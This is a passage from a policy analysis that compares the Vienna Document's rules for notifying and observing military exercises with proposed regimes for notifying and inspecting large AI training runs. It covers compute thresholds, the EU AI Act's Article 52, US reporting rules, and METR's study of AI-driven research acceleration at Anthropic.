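Lower thresholds would have made evasion harder, because a state would have had to split its exercises into more pieces. But lower thresholds would not have settled when several pieces count as one exercise, which was the main dispute over Zapad.

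### FLOP, chips or money

For AI, a threshold could be based on training compute in FLOP, cluster size or money spent. Cluster size is the closest to a count of tanks, but it doesn't measure how long a run lasts. The cluster of 16,000 chips in the earlier example took 65 days to finish its run, and a cluster four times as large could have done the same work in about 16 days. A threshold of 50,000 chips would cover only the larger cluster, although both would produce the same model. It would also cover large clusters used only to answer customers' questions.

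Spending is familiar to accountants and easy to explain to legislators. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a cost of more than $100 million. But the cost of the same run depends on whether the developer owns or rents its chips, what discount it gets, and whether it counts salaries and failed experiments. The example run would cost about $50 million at $2 an hour per chip and about $100 million at $4, with no difference in the model.

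FLOP are the best of the three measures for a rule about individual models, because they measure the computation that goes into a model regardless of equipment or price. A regime could still copy the Vienna Document and use more than one measure, for instance by requiring notice of any run that exceeds a FLOP threshold or occupies more than a set number of chips. Other states could partly check the number of chips from outside.

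### The thresholds in use and proposed

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds in laws with those in proposals for international agreements. The proposals come from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The last column of the table below shows how long 100,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold at 40 per cent utilisation.

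| Threshold in FLOP | Where it appears | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Proposal by Miotti and Wasil | 25 seconds |
| 10²³ | Proposal by Bilge | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Proposal by Trager and colleagues | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; proposal by PauseAI | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked; SB 1047 | 29 days |

California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish the compute of their largest models, so comparisons with actual runs rely on estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. The example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require notice under a threshold of 10²⁵ but not under one of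 10²⁶.

The lowest proposed thresholds would not suit a notification regime. A single server with eight H100s could reach 10²¹ FLOP in about four days, so governments would receive notices from university laboratories and small firms and would struggle to find the important ones. The people who proposed such thresholds mostly wanted stricter controls than notification. Miotti and Wasil wanted an international consortium to develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge wanted a joint laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, with a ban on those above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

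Their use of successive thresholds is still worth copying, because it resembles the Vienna Document's separate levels for notice and observation. States could, for example, require notice of runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and invite observers to those of at least 10²⁷. The lower threshold would cover the leading developers and perhaps some of their closest followers, and observers would visit only the largest runs.

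### Why a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, by improving the design of the network, choosing better data and wasting less of each chip's work. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. A fixed threshold that covered models with this ability at first would soon miss new models with the same ability.

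Chips are also getting cheaper and faster, so each year more developers can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of notices grows, and many concern models that no longer stand out. A fixed threshold can therefore become too high to cover efficient models with dangerous abilities and also too low to single out the leading developers. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

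Miotti and Wasil proposed meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought revisions might be needed every couple of months. The EU AI Act, the Biden order and SB 1047 all left it to an official body to revise their thresholds. An international regime would need something similar, because a threshold that could change only with every member's consent could remain frozen, as the Vienna Document has.

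States could also agree in advance on a formula, such as requiring notice of any run that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run declared so far. This would keep the number of notices manageable without a new negotiation each year. But the threshold would rise with the largest runs while better methods made smaller runs more capable, so runs that posed a specific danger could fall below it. The formula would work best for tracking the leading developers.

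### What counts towards the total

Even with an agreed threshold, two honest developers could report very different compute totals for the same model. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement over whether to count only pre-training or also later improvements and everyday use of the model. This choice has become important because developers now use much of their compute outside pre-training.

In this example, the developer of the earlier 400-billion-parameter model also owns a model with one trillion parameters. The larger model writes synthetic data, which is artificial text for the smaller model to train on. It also serves as a teacher in distillation, where the smaller model learns to reproduce the larger one's predictions. The calculations use the earlier figures of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated or read, and 6 for each token trained on.

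| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: training on 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 30 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
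| Synthetic data: the larger model writes 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Distillation on 2.5 trillion tokens, both models | (2 × 10¹² + 6 × 4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Earlier training of the larger model on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) | 12 × 10²⁵ | 21.7 × 10²⁵ |

The total is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer counts only pre-training and six times as much if it counts everything. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the model whichever way the developer counts. At 5 × 10²⁵, coverage would depend on whether the attempts in reinforcement learning count. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the model only if the developer included the earlier training of the larger model.

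There is a good case for counting every stage up to distillation. The developer does all of this work to make the new model, and a rule that left out one stage would encourage developers to move work there. The EU AI Act's preamble similarly includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with pre-training.

The earlier training of the larger model is different, because if its compute counted towards every model that learned from it, a tiny model distilled in an afternoon would start with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and need its own notice. The larger model would already have required notice when its developer trained it. But a small model can inherit much of its teacher's ability, so a notice that left the teacher out entirely would omit important information. The small model's developer could name the teacher without adding its compute to the total, even if another company had made the teacher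 and never published that figure.

The count should exclude everyday use of the finished model. If customers generated 200 trillion tokens with it, that would add 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than all the stages up to distillation combined. That figure would measure the model's popularity, and nobody could know it before training began.

### When several computations are one run

A developer may train a model in stages, months apart, or use several data centres for one stage. It may also divide the work among subsidiaries or partner companies. There are ordinary reasons to do this, such as a shortage of electricity at one site. But if the threshold applied to each site or stage separately, a very large run could consist entirely of parts too small to require notification, as the Zapad military exercise did by Russia's count.

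The threshold should therefore apply to the model. All computation that contributes to the same set of parameters would count as one run, wherever it took place and whoever paid for it. This test is clearer than "single operational command" because each stage of training starts from the parameters the previous stage produced, and a developer has records of both. It would also address the worry Giles raised about NATO exercises, since two unrelated models trained in the same month would remain two runs.

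Some cases would still be difficult, such as when a company trains ten specialised models from one pre-trained model, or merges the parameters of models that separate teams had trained. A simple rule for the first case would be to count the compute used to train the original model towards each new model's total, and to require a new notice only after substantial further training. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate, lower limit for this kind of further training.

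The rules would also need to settle who gives notice when a run crosses borders. Under the Vienna Document, the state on whose territory an exercise takes place must give notice, even if none of its forces take part. Other participating states must also give notice if their involvement reaches the threshold. The same arrangement would work when a company rents chips abroad. The country hosting the data centre would give one notice, and the developer's government would give another.

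An AI regime would have little need for an exemption like the one for snap exercises. An army has reason to call an exercise without warning its soldiers, but a developer's engineers would know in advance about a run that requires tens of thousands of reserved chips. The one reasonable exception is for a run that is extended beyond its original plan. A developer might plan to use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, find that the model is still improving and decide to continue beyond 10²⁶. It should be able to give notice when it makes that decision, without pausing the run for six weeks.

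### Triggers other than compute

Some researchers doubt that compute is a good enough guide to risk, because the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. One alternative is to require notice of models with dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. PauseAI includes expected abilities in its proposed threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce.

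Capability tests are also difficult to interpret. Small changes in wording can alter a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A developer could also avoid a capability trigger by not running the test. Such triggers are therefore a poor basis for notice before training starts. They would be more useful during a run, when a developer could be required to report any unexpected ability it found in a partly trained model, even if the run was below the compute threshold.

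Another option is to apply the threshold to developers instead of individual runs. Any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or that controlled more than a set number of chips, would have to announce all its major projects. It could not avoid this requirement by splitting a run or moving work from pre-training to synthetic data. The rule would also cover an efficient new method that a leading laboratory tested at small scale. But it would miss newcomers and secret government projects, and large companies would have to report more routine work. It is best used alongside a compute threshold that applies to everyone.

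Neither compute nor company size measures how much AI systems contribute to AI research. A developer could use existing models to design experiments, write the code and choose the next training method. The models would do this work after their own training had ended, so it would not appear in any run's compute total until it led to a new model large enough to require notice. By then the most important advance might already have happened. Scholefield and colleagues list AI development among the dangerous abilities identified in earlier work on evaluations, but a model's ability to do AI research does not show how much a developer uses it for that purpose.

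A trigger based on any use of AI in research would be useless, since programmers at AI companies routinely write code with it. A narrower trigger could apply when AI systems control more than a set amount of computing capacity for research and start new experiments without a person approving each one. The company's records of who used which chips would show how much capacity the systems controlled, but outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether a person had made the decisions or only approved what the system proposed.

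## The notice: what is told, to whom and how early

When a planned exercise reaches a Vienna Document threshold, the host state must notify every other participating state in writing at least 42 days before the exercise starts. Under the OSCE's 1999 text, the notice must include the exercise's name and general purpose, the states taking part, the level of command in charge, and the start and end dates.

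The host then gives the number of troops from each state and lists the units down to the brigade or regiment, with their superior headquarters. It gives the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, anti-tank missile launchers, artillery and helicopters. If it expects aircraft to fly 200 or more sorties, it must include the air forces too. It also reports any naval gunfire at targets on shore.

The rest of the notice covers place and time. The host gives the area's coordinates and divides the exercise into phases, such as deployment, active exercise and recovery. For each phase, it lists the dates, area and tactical purpose and adds a short description. This detail makes the notice more useful as a warning. If a host has written that its forces will withdraw by 20 September and two brigades are still in the field on the 25th, its neighbours can ask why they haven't left.

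### The calendar and the limits on very large exercises

States also learn about most exercises much earlier. By 15 November, each state sends the others a calendar of its notifiable activities for the following year. Each entry is a shorter version of the later notice and gives the purpose, area, planned dates, expected number of troops and command. A state that plans no such activities must report that too.

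If plans change after November, a state may wait until the 42-day notice to report a new date or a different number of troops. But it must tell the others immediately if it cancels an exercise or reduces it below the threshold. It must report an activity missing from the calendar as soon as possible, and such additions "should be as few as possible".

The Vienna Document's "constraining provisions" also limit how often a state may hold very large exercises. An exercise can fall under these limits because of its number of troops, tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery pieces.

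| Troops | Or battle tanks | Most that one state may hold |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40,000 | More than 900 | One in three calendar years |
| More than 25,000, up to 40,000 | More than 400 | Three in a calendar year |
| More than 13,000, up to 40,000 | More than 300 | Six in a calendar year, including those in the row above |
| More than 13,000 | More than 300 | Three at the same time |

The largest exercises also need the longest notice. To hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops in September 2028, a state would have to send an outline by 15 November 2026, a calendar entry by 15 November 2027 and the full notice in the summer of 2028. If it missed either November deadline, it could not hold the exercise.

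The limits on frequency would not transfer well to AI. An army that has used up its quota can still train its soldiers in smaller exercises, but a rule that allowed one run above 10²⁷ FLOP every three years would restrict a leading developer's main business.

The rule that larger activities need longer notice would be easier to copy. A developer that wants to train a model on a million chips has to arrange buildings and electricity long before it decides how to design the model, so it could give a rough date and size for the run a year or two ahead. Smaller runs would need only the ordinary notice.

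### The American order of 2023 and the proposed rule

The nearest American counterpart began with President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, who owned and held the models' parameters, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

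The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. The White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before they were released.

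The department then proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. The draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, had two triggers: a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would fall just below the peak threshold, but in 8-bit arithmetic about 51,000 would exceed it.

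Companies would have reported by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing any such run or cluster planned for the next six months. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security would then have sent them questions on the same subjects as the order. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from a filing and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

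The duty covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The department thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run.

Despite the six-month notice period, the fixed reporting dates meant that a run could start before it had to be reported. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July. With 100,000 H100s, the run could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of May. The detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August. The Vienna Document avoids this problem because it requires notice 42 days before each exercise starts.

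The proposed rule also differed from the Vienna Document in who received the information. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such data unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence, so other countries would normally not have received it. The department's main concern was whether American defence manufacturers would have access to safe and secure models. The proposed rule specified no penalty for failing to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

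### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The EU has the closest counterpart now in force. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will.

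The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when the two-week notification period begins. Since developers reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the developer must track actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the Act.

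The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, the developer should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how it calculated the estimate. It need not give the dates of the run, its location or the number of chips. A comparable notice of a military exercise would give the number of troops but not the place or dates.

Developers have to provide much more if they want an exemption. A developer that argues its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, must supply evidence about the model's abilities, such as actual or forecast test results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size, data and training methods. The Commission may therefore receive the most detailed notices about models that their developers believe pose no systemic risk. Safeguards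 do not count as grounds for an exemption, and the developer's other duties continue while the Commission decides.

If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the developer. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *General FAQ* dates the duty to notify from 2 August 2025 and the power to fine from 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

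The Act applies to companies outside the EU that offer their models there, so an American or Chinese developer may have to notify a foreign authority. Article 52 is therefore more international than the American rule would have been, but the Commission does not have to pass the notice to other governments. It publishes a list of models with systemic risk, and must protect trade secrets when it does so.

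The link to the European market also leaves a gap. Under the FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that trains a model outside Europe and uses it only for its own research could therefore argue that it owes no notice, even if the model helps to build a much more powerful one.

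### State laws and disclosure of AI's role in research

The American state laws on frontier AI mostly apply at a later stage. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach.

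These laws can make developers prepare for risks before release, but they do not require advance notice of training runs. In California, a developer could start a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without announcing it, and the state might not learn about the model until its release. If the developer used 100,000 H100s, the release would come nearly five months after the run began at the earliest.

Federal legislation could replace the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI to write the three states' measures into federal law and then prevent states from adding their own. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a draft from two members of the House would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models"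 for three years. That ban would probably cover a state duty to announce training runs, since training is part of development.

The Senate has its own drafts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one that would also override state AI laws. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. A power to block a model is more forceful than a duty to give notice, but officials who first hear of a model when it is ready for release have little time to decide whether to block it.

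Another proposal, a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concerns the research that comes before a large run. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the framework on 26 October 2026 in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI had already described such a system in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

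The August version would apply to developers that had trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter they would send the federal government a confidential report on how far they had automated their research. The report would give the share of computing capacity that AI systems used for autonomous work and the share of the results that people had checked. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the number of hours of human research the AI systems had replaced, but an auditor would have to be able to check the main figures.

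If the level of automation changed significantly between reports, a developer would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted this arrangement from the reports that listed companies send to the American financial regulator. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

ARI's proposal would partly address the problem that AI systems can speed up research without any single run crossing a compute threshold. For example, if the share of a company's research computing controlled by AI systems rose from 10 to 40 per cent in a month, the government would hear about it within days, possibly long before the company used the results in a large training run.

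ARI also wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on unspecified grounds. If so, the federal government already intervenes at release, although it never began collecting the regular reports on planned training that the 2024 rule would have required.

### How much warning a notice gives

The value of a notice depends on how fast the cluster works. One H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, so 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation deliver:

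100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

That comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The table compares this cluster with one ten times as large, at the same utilisation.

| Training compute | With 100,000 H100-equivalents | With 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 146 days | 15 days |

If a developer made its estimate on the day training began and used the full two weeks that EU law allows, the smaller cluster would have performed 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the notice arrived. The larger one would have performed 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be almost finished. A developer that made its estimate two months ahead would have to notify the Commission more than six weeks before the start. The amount of warning therefore depends on when the developer knows the size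 of the run, and outsiders would find that date hard to establish.

A rule requiring notice 42 days before a run starts would give the same minimum warning for both clusters. The smaller cluster would pass 10²⁶ FLOP 71 days after the notice, and the larger one 45 days after it. Faster chips would shorten the run but not the 42 days before it.

Other states could use those six weeks to compare the notice with the developer's chip declaration and to ask questions. Under the deadlines in the Commerce Department's draft, a developer that received questions on the first day would have to answer by day 30. If follow-up questions came at once, it would have to clarify its answers by day 37, five days before training began. A two-week notice period would end before the first answers were due.

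Notice would not give other states a right to delay the run. A compulsory wait, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed between generations of models, would be a separate measure.

A six-week notice period would rarely require a developer to leave chips idle, though developers might object that it is too long in a competitive industry. A developer could give notice while still preparing the run and use the chips for other work in the meantime. It could also change the model's design during those weeks if the notice did not describe the design. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for the full 42 days would cost about $200 million at the earlier price of $2 an hour per chip.

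The objection is stronger when a company unexpectedly gets the chance to rent a large cluster. In that case, states could accept two weeks' notice before the run starts if it was already in the annual calendar. This would give companies a reason to list their plans early, and other states would still have had a rough idea of the run for months.

### A model notice

The notice below describes an invented run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The developer would send it by 18 January 2027, 42 days before training began. The notice follows the order of a Vienna Document notice as far as possible, with chips and compute in place of troops and tanks.

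| Field | Sample entry | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Name of run and contact | Run A; an official who can answer questions | Harmless |
| Developer and states involved | A company based in state P, using a data centre in state Q | Harmless for a known company; militarily sensitive for a secret government project |
| General purpose | Civilian model for text and software | Harmless in general terms; militarily sensitive if it describes a planned military use |
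| Start and end dates | 1 March to 25 July 2027 | Commercially sensitive, since rivals could estimate the release date |
| Planned training compute | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Commercially sensitive, since it indicates the size of the investment |
| Site | Entry number in the chip register | Harmless if the site is already declared; militarily sensitive if it is secret |
| Chips assigned | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Commercially sensitive |
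| Phases | Pre-training until 10 June, then reinforcement learning | Commercially sensitive, since it reveals something about the method |
| Earlier models used | One teacher model; no existing parameters | Commercially sensitive |
| Related runs and changes to the calendar | No related runs; start one month later than planned | Harmless unless it reveals a secret project |
| Planned safety tests | Tests for cyber and biological abilities at 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly harmless; detailed results could be militarily sensitive |
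| Protection of parameters | Confirmation that the site meets an agreed security standard | Harmless as a general statement; details could help thieves or foreign spies |

Other states could judge the size and timing of the run without knowing the number of parameters, the network design, the training data or the code, all of which a rival could use to copy the model. The American order asked for cybersecurity details, which a company might reasonably give its own government but not a foreign one.

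Leaving a sensitive field out of the notice may not keep it secret, because others may be able to calculate it from the remaining fields. Anyone who knows the planned compute and the dates can assume 40 per cent utilisation and calculate that the run needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The notice would have to be less precise to keep that number secret. If it gave the compute only as a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the same calculation would yield between 20,000 and 200,000 chips. Other states would still know that a very large run was about to begin.

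Under the Vienna Document, states send the same information to every participating state. An AI developer could instead send the full notice to its own government, which would forward a shorter version to the other states. The shorter version could contain the run's name, developer, general purpose, start date, compute range, register entry and contact. If the data centre was in another country, that country's government would also need the full entry on the site and the chips.

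This arrangement would protect commercial secrets better than sending everything to every state. But other states would have to trust the forwarding government, which might shorten a notice to hide something important. The United States would have to make sure its confidentiality rules allowed it to share the short version. Under the Defense Production Act, that could require a decision by the president or a new law.

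### Runs that restart, grow or stop

Large training runs rarely go exactly to plan. Chips break and software fails, and sometimes the model stops improving or its performance suddenly gets worse. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, so they can resume from an earlier point instead of starting again.

If the invented run failed on day 60 and the developer returned to a checkpoint from day 50, it would lose ten days of work and end on day 156, provided the chips restarted at once. This would still be the same run, so the developer would only need to send a new end date. Requiring a new 42-day notice would leave the cluster idle needlessly, since the other states would already know about the run.

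If the developer started again with new parameters on day 60, the final model would still need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the cluster would have performed about 7 × 10²⁶ by the time the run ended on day 206. Another state that measured the site's electricity use might conclude that the developer had hidden nearly 30 per cent of the work. The developer could explain the difference in a short notice of the restart. If the new attempt had a different purpose or was much larger, the developer should treat it as a new run and give full notice.

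Extensions require faster reporting than restarts because they add to the compute used to train the final model. A regime could require an update whenever the planned total rose by 25%. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would complete that extra training in about a week and the cluster of one million in less than a day, so a quarterly report would be far too late. ARI's limit of four business days, counted from the decision to continue, would be a reasonable maximum.

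Article 52 is weaker on this point. The European Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that had reported a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore continue training it to 5 × 10²⁶ without notifying again under Article 52, although it would have to keep its technical documentation up to date. If another company continues the training, the Commission says that company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a second company could add 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching this limit.

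An abandoned run needs a more informative notice than a cancelled exercise. When an army cancels an exercise, the troops stay in their barracks or return to them. A developer that stops training after 40 days on the smaller cluster still has a model trained with about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it could use, sell or continue training a year later. The cancellation notice should therefore state the compute used so far and whether the developer has kept the parameters. If the developer later resumes the run, the compute count should continue from the earlier total.

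Developers could also announce runs that they never meant to carry out. A company might do this to impress investors, or a government might list many possible runs so that a real one attracts less attention. Neither would have to lie openly, because plans for large projects often change. The seven quarterly confirmations in the American draft would help a little, since the government could keep asking what had happened to an announced run. An annual comparison of planned, completed and cancelled runs would show which states and companies regularly announced far more runs than they carried out.

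## Observer visits during a training run

Observers check whether a host is doing what its notice said it would do. When an exercise reaches the Vienna Document's observation threshold, the host must invite every other participating state, and each may send up to two observers. The OSCE now has 57 participating states, so one exercise could bring up to 112 observers. They can be officers or civilians, including staff from embassies in the host country, and they have diplomatic immunity during the visit. Under the 1999 OSCE text, their task is to confirm that the exercise is "non-threatening in character" and matches the notice.

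The host opens the visit with a briefing on the exercise's purpose and phases and on any changes since the notice, and gives the observers a map and a daily schedule. At least once a day, the host's officers explain how the exercise is developing. Observers must have a chance to see combat and support units from every division taking part, and the host should let them visit smaller units and talk to commanders and troops where possible. The document also encourages hosts to fly observers over the area, preferably by helicopter, so that they can judge the size of the exercise. At the end, the observers discuss what they saw with one another and with the host's officials.

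Observers may bring binoculars, maps, cameras, dictaphones and hand-held night-vision devices, but the host can examine these first and limit their use near sensitive sites. Observers must follow their guides. They can ask for changes to the programme, which the host grants "if possible". The host may keep them away from restricted locations and defence installations, but it must let them contact their embassies, and the document gives it no right to edit what they report home.

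### What visitors can learn by looking

An experienced officer can learn a lot by watching troops for a few days. The simplest check is to compare the number of tanks in the field with the number in the notice. The officer can also see whether the troops are practising attack or defence and how well they handle their equipment. Support units often reveal more than tanks do, because a two-week exercise needs much less ammunition, fuel and medical care than a war. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which they took as a sign of readiness for war.

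Observers would have much less to look at in a data centre. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the level suggested earlier for inviting observers. It could do this in 146 days with 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as in the invented notice. Visitors would see about 25,000 eight-chip servers, along with cables and cooling pipes. If the host let them look closely, they could check the type of chip and estimate how many there were. Fast network links would show that the chips could work together on one model.

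Observers touring the building could not tell what the chips were computing, since the same servers could be training a model, answering customers' questions or generating synthetic data. The people in charge of the run might work in another city. The observers could therefore confirm the site's entry in the chip register but would learn little about the run.

### What observers of a run would need

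Most parts of a military observation programme have a usable counterpart in a visit to a training run. Observers would need access to the developer's records and staff as well as the building.

| At a military exercise | During a training run | What observers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening briefing, map and schedule | Briefing on the model's purpose, planned compute, sites and stages | Whether the plan still matches the notice |
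| Sight of the units in the field | Logs of which chips worked on the run and for how long | Whether the run is the declared size |
| Sight of the manoeuvres | Test results at agreed checkpoints | What the model can do so far |
| Talks with commanders and troops | Interviews with researchers, engineers and safety staff | Whether staff describe the work as the briefing did |
| Closing discussion | Meeting after the final tests | Why the run departed from the plan |

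Observers could find problems in the logs that they would miss on a tour. In the 10²⁷ FLOP run, the developer should have completed half the work by day 73. Suppose the logs show only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because 80,000 of the 200,000 chips have been used for something else. Over the full 146 days, those chips could perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a second run that needs its own notice. Observers could then ask what the other project was. But the developer writes the logs, so a dishonest developer could alter them, and other states would need inspections or technical checks to detect this.

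Observers could visit at the start of the run, again when it passed 10²⁶ FLOP after about 15 days, and at the end of each main stage, without having to stay throughout. Early test results could understate the model's eventual abilities, because a model often performs poorly at practical tasks until reinforcement learning has taught it to carry them out. If the final visit came before that stage, observers could wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Where results would be dangerous to share in detail, such as answers about making a pathogen, the developer could report only whether the model had passed an agreed level.

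Interviews would help observers interpret the numbers. An engineer could explain why the run had used fewer chips than planned, or which abilities the tests failed to measure. Staff might speak more freely without a manager in the room, but a host that could choose whom the observers met would still greatly influence what they heard.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

The closest existing practice is the work of METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for data analysis.

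METR received far more information than a notice of a training run would contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data. It includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also learned when unreleased models had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that such a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

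The results appeared on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

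The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later acceleration. The benchmark scores alone are therefore fairly weak support for a doubling, and METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish.

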